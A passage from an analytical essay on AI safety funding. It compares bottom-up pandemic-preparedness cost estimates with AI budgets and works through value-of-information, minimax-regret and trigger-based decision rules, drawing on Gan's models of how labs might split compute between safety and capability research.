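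Measuring one factor perfectly would reduce the spread only from 54 to 26. If one factor were uncertain a hundredfold and the other two tenfold, the spread would be about 280. Eliminating one of the tenfold uncertainties would reduce it to 170, while eliminating the hundredfold one would reduce it to 26. It therefore makes sense to work on the most uncertain factor first. In AI safety, that factor is probably how much risk a given effort removes. Counts of staff and money get more attention because they are easier to improve.

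### Costing a list of measures

All these budgets are *top-down*, because they start from a total such as a share of GDP. A *bottom-up* estimate starts with a list of needed measures and adds up their costs. The G20 High Level Independent Panel did this for pandemics in 2021 and concluded that governments needed to add $171 billion over five years.

| Measures | Extra public money over five years |
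|---|---|
| Networks to detect and track outbreaks | $74 billion |
| Health systems that can cope with an outbreak | $63 billion |
| Capacity to develop, make and supply vaccines, tests and treatments | $34 billion |

The panel started from two studies, by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the consultancy McKinsey, which listed the functions that countries and global bodies would need and estimated their cost. It assumed that 60% of the ten-year cost would fall in the first five years, to make up for a long period of neglect. It then deducted what private companies would pay, which it put at 15% of the cost of research and 30% of the cost of manufacturing capacity. Finally, it assigned outside help to cover 88% of low-income countries' costs and 24% of middle-income countries' costs. International funding came to about $75 billion, or $15 billion a year, which the panel called the absolute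 minimum.

The total depends on which items are counted. The panel left out measures against drug-resistant infections, at $9 billion a year, and the general strengthening of weak health systems, which would have added $89 billion to the international bill and more than doubled it. The two studies also included different items. Figures based on the WHO's study gave a total of $131 billion, and those based on McKinsey's gave $194 billion, although both studies had used the same underlying estimates for individual countries.

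Other cost estimates differ much more. *How feasible is it to mobilize $31 billion a year* (Shahid, Schäferhoff and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier estimates for pandemic preparedness ranged from $1.6 billion to $43 billion a year, depending on the method, the activities and the countries included. *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness*, prepared by the WHO and the World Bank for the G20 in 2022, put the total need at $31.1 billion a year, of which at least $10.5 billion would have to be new international money. Shahid and colleagues put the shortfall at $15.5 billion, because they distrusted the assumptions about how much existing funding covered. Think Global Health's *Rethinking Financial Estimates* blames such disagreements for stalling progress.

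Bottom-up estimates can therefore be as uncertain as top-down ones, but they are easier to argue about because critics can dispute specific items, which they can't do with a figure like "1% of GDP". A group of economists, for example, said that vaccine factories would cost more than the panel had allowed.

The G20 High Level Independent Panel later used both methods. Its *Closing the Deal* (2025) kept the $15 billion and added a benchmark that each country spend 0.1–0.2% of its GDP on preparedness, or $110–220 billion worldwide. The world had already spent $230 billion in 2022, more than the top of that range. But rich countries spent $122 per person and the poorest $3.50, and the panel expected spending to fall as memories of Covid-19 faded. Total spending can meet a threshold even if most of the places the threshold is meant to protect spend too little. The same could happen in AI if one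 careful company spent enough for five companies and its rivals spent nothing.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable list for AI, but some items would be easy to price. Running testing institutes the size of Britain's in ten countries would cost about $0.9 billion a year in total. Giving safety a quarter of the compute at five companies the size of Anthropic would cost about $22 billion a year, based on Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026. Together, these measures would cost about $23 billion a year, a thirteenth of the 1% threshold of $300 billion. The two figures are compatible because the threshold is an estimate of what protection might be worth, and these two measures might not provide that protection.

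Research on unsolved problems is hard to price. The pandemic panel was able to exclude basic research because doctors already know what a surveillance laboratory or a vaccine factory is for. A list for AI that excluded such research would omit what many people in the field consider the main task. If the list included it, the total would be as uncertain as the difficulty of the problem, which in the earlier example ranged from $1 billion to $10 trillion. A bottom-up list would therefore help most with measures that people already know how to carry out, such as testing, security and monitoring.

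### Decisions that need only the sign of the gap

Many decisions only require knowing whether more effort is worthwhile. A donor with $10 million will make the same choice whether the field is short by $1 billion or $300 billion, because the donation is far too small to close either gap. The same is true of a company deciding whether to hire one more safety researcher, or a legislature deciding whether to cut a testing institute. They need to know whether the next dollar or person would do more good in AI safety than elsewhere. This is harder to establish than whether a gap exists, but much easier than estimating the gap's size.

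The size of the gap matters when a decision is large enough to close or overshoot it. A government needs to know the size to set a tax, to choose between a 5% and a 25% compute floor, or to decide how many specialists universities should train over the next decade. Someone proposing to halt AI development also needs to know it, because the case for a halt depends on smaller measures not being enough.

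In the example with three uncertain factors, a $30 billion programme has about a 97% chance of being worth its price. If the same programme costs $300 billion, the chance is about even. Anyone who accepts the ranges needs no further argument for the cheaper version. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 0.01% would not accept them, and with the other two factors at their middle values would find the programme worth only $3.4 billion. The sceptic and those who accept the ranges would have to settle whether the risk is closer to 0.01% or to 1%, and refining the other inputs would not help.

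### Whether to measure first

Further measurement is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. For example, a government might be considering a $30 billion research programme that it thinks has a 40% chance of preventing $100 billion of harm and would otherwise achieve nothing. The expected benefit is $40 billion, so the government should go ahead if it has to decide today. But it could first run a $1 billion trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time.

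| Plan | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|
| Start the programme now | $10 billion |
| Learn for certain, at no cost, whether it will work | $28 billion |
| Run the trial first, with no loss from waiting | $17.8 billion |
| Run the trial first, with a quarter of the benefit lost by waiting | $9.8 billion |

If the government knew in advance whether the research would work, it would spend the $30 billion only in the 40% of cases where it does. It would gain $70 billion in each of those cases, or $28 billion on average, compared with $10 billion without that knowledge. The $18 billion difference is the *value of perfect information*, and no study can be worth more than that. The trial leads to a useful programme 32% of the time and a wasted one 12% of the time, for an average gain of $18.8 billion before the cost of the trial. That is $8.8 billion more than the government would gain without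 the trial, or almost half the value of perfect information.

Waiting for a trial's results can cancel the whole gain from running it. If the delay reduces the benefit of a successful programme from $100 billion to $75 billion, the government does slightly better by starting the programme immediately. This is the usual argument for acting early on AI, and it is sound when delay would greatly reduce the benefit. People who expect dangerous systems to be decades away have time to run the trial first.

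The trial is also useless if the programme costs only $5 billion. The government should then go ahead even after a bad result, because the research would still have a 14% chance of preventing $100 billion of harm. Similarly, suppose the four companies actually have twice the 373 safety staff that outsiders found. Safety staff would have to grow fivefold rather than tenfold to reach a third of all staff, but every company that accepts that threshold would still need to hire.

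Gan's two papers suggest different priorities for measurement because they assume different rules. If a regulator promises to keep risk below a ceiling and also to limit delay, it has to know how productive safety research is, since that determines whether it can keep both promises. Good evidence also lets it keep them while giving up less of the value of AI services. In Gan's scenario, a regulator that knows only that productivity is just high enough for one safe plan has to give up 13% of the value of those services to customers over five years. If it knows that productivity is at the level Gan assumes, it can choose a plan that gives up 4.1%.

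If a regulator instead fixes how much compute goes to safety, safety productivity affects how much risk remains but hardly changes which split is best. Gan finds that it is then more useful to know whether safety research also speeds up capability research. In one case, knowing this would eliminate the largest loss from choosing a rule under uncertainty, 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce that loss at all. He cautions that the exercise assumes free and perfect information, so it doesn't show what a real study of safety productivity would be worth.

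### Choosing a rule by least regret

Sometimes a government has to commit before it can learn more, and its advisers can't agree on probabilities. One method that doesn't need probabilities is *minimax regret*. The regret of an option in a given situation is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that situation. The government picks the option whose largest regret across the situations is smallest.

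In the next example, AI would cause expected harm worth $200 billion if nothing were done. If research works, spending $30 billion reduces the harm to $80 billion and spending $100 billion reduces it to zero. If research doesn't work, the harm stays at $200 billion. The middle columns show spending plus harm.

| Budget | Total cost if research works | Total cost if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
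| Nothing | $200 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| $30 billion | $110 billion | $230 billion | $30 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $300 billion | $100 billion |

The minimax regret rule selects the $30 billion budget. Considering only the worst case would lead to spending nothing here, but minimax regret also counts the opportunity missed by doing nothing.

Its weakness is that it ignores how likely each situation is. The $30 billion saves $90 billion if research works and wastes $30 billion if it doesn't, so on average it pays only if the chance of success is above 25%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% has good reason to reject the budget, even though it has the least regret. Adding another budget or situation to the table can also change which budget has the least regret. The method is therefore useful for people who agree on what could happen but not on how likely it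 is, and much less useful when they disagree about what belongs in the table.

Gan applies it to dividing a lab's compute, using 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten versions where safety research does not also advance capabilities, the fixed rule with the least regret leaves the risk of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the fixed rule a regulator would choose if they knew which version was true. This is because a regulator can tell in advance what each rule will cost customers, and the rules rank in nearly the same order in all ten versions.

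In the other three versions, safety research also speeds up capabilities. Customers then get better models sooner and lose less than expected, so a regulator who had known this could have required more safety research for the same loss to customers. A fixed rule misses that opportunity. A rule with a planned review may fix this without a long wait for certainty, because the review could raise the safety share once companies know how large the effect is. Low regret doesn't guarantee safety, because even the best available rule may leave a very high risk.

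### Effort that steps up at a trigger

A plan can also commit to more safety effort only if a stated event occurs. ptd proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute once their models reach 205 points on a capability index, and IFP proposes that they shift resources after they cross an agreed level of risk. Such plans appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because those who think the event will never happen don't expect to have to make the extra effort.

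In 2021, the G20 High Level Independent Panel recommended that development banks release pandemic funds automatically when agreed triggers are met, such as the WHO declaring an international emergency. It warned that without rules agreed in advance, each government may wait for another to pay. But a trigger only helps if there is money to release. Four years later, the panel found that there was no mechanism for financing pandemic response like the fund for preparedness, and that too little work had gone into estimating what a response would cost.

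A trigger also has to come early enough for the safety effort to be ready before AI reaches the dangerous level. If AI capability doubled every four months, and testing a model, reaching a decision and hiring a team took a year, capability would double three times before the team was ready. The trigger would therefore have to be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. An early trigger produces more false alarms, and companies that have responded to several of them may stop cooperating. How early to set the trigger therefore depends on how disruptive the response would be. Weak evidence is enough to justify a month of extra testing, but not a halt to development.

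Some kinds of effort are badly suited to waiting. In Gan's model, the best plans do more research early instead of stepping it up at an alarm, because research that starts at an alarm has less danger left to reduce. This result depends on his assumption that knowledge from weak models still applies to strong ones. If most of it doesn't, the case for waiting is stronger.

A sensible plan might therefore fund research and training in advance and use triggers only for measures that work quickly, such as restricting who can use a model, adding monitors or pausing a training run. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to monitoring their models' capabilities and to outside audits. The monitoring and audits could supply some of the information needed for triggers. However, Gan notes that the accord does not set an amount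 of compute for safety research or specify whether it would be taken from customers or from capability research.
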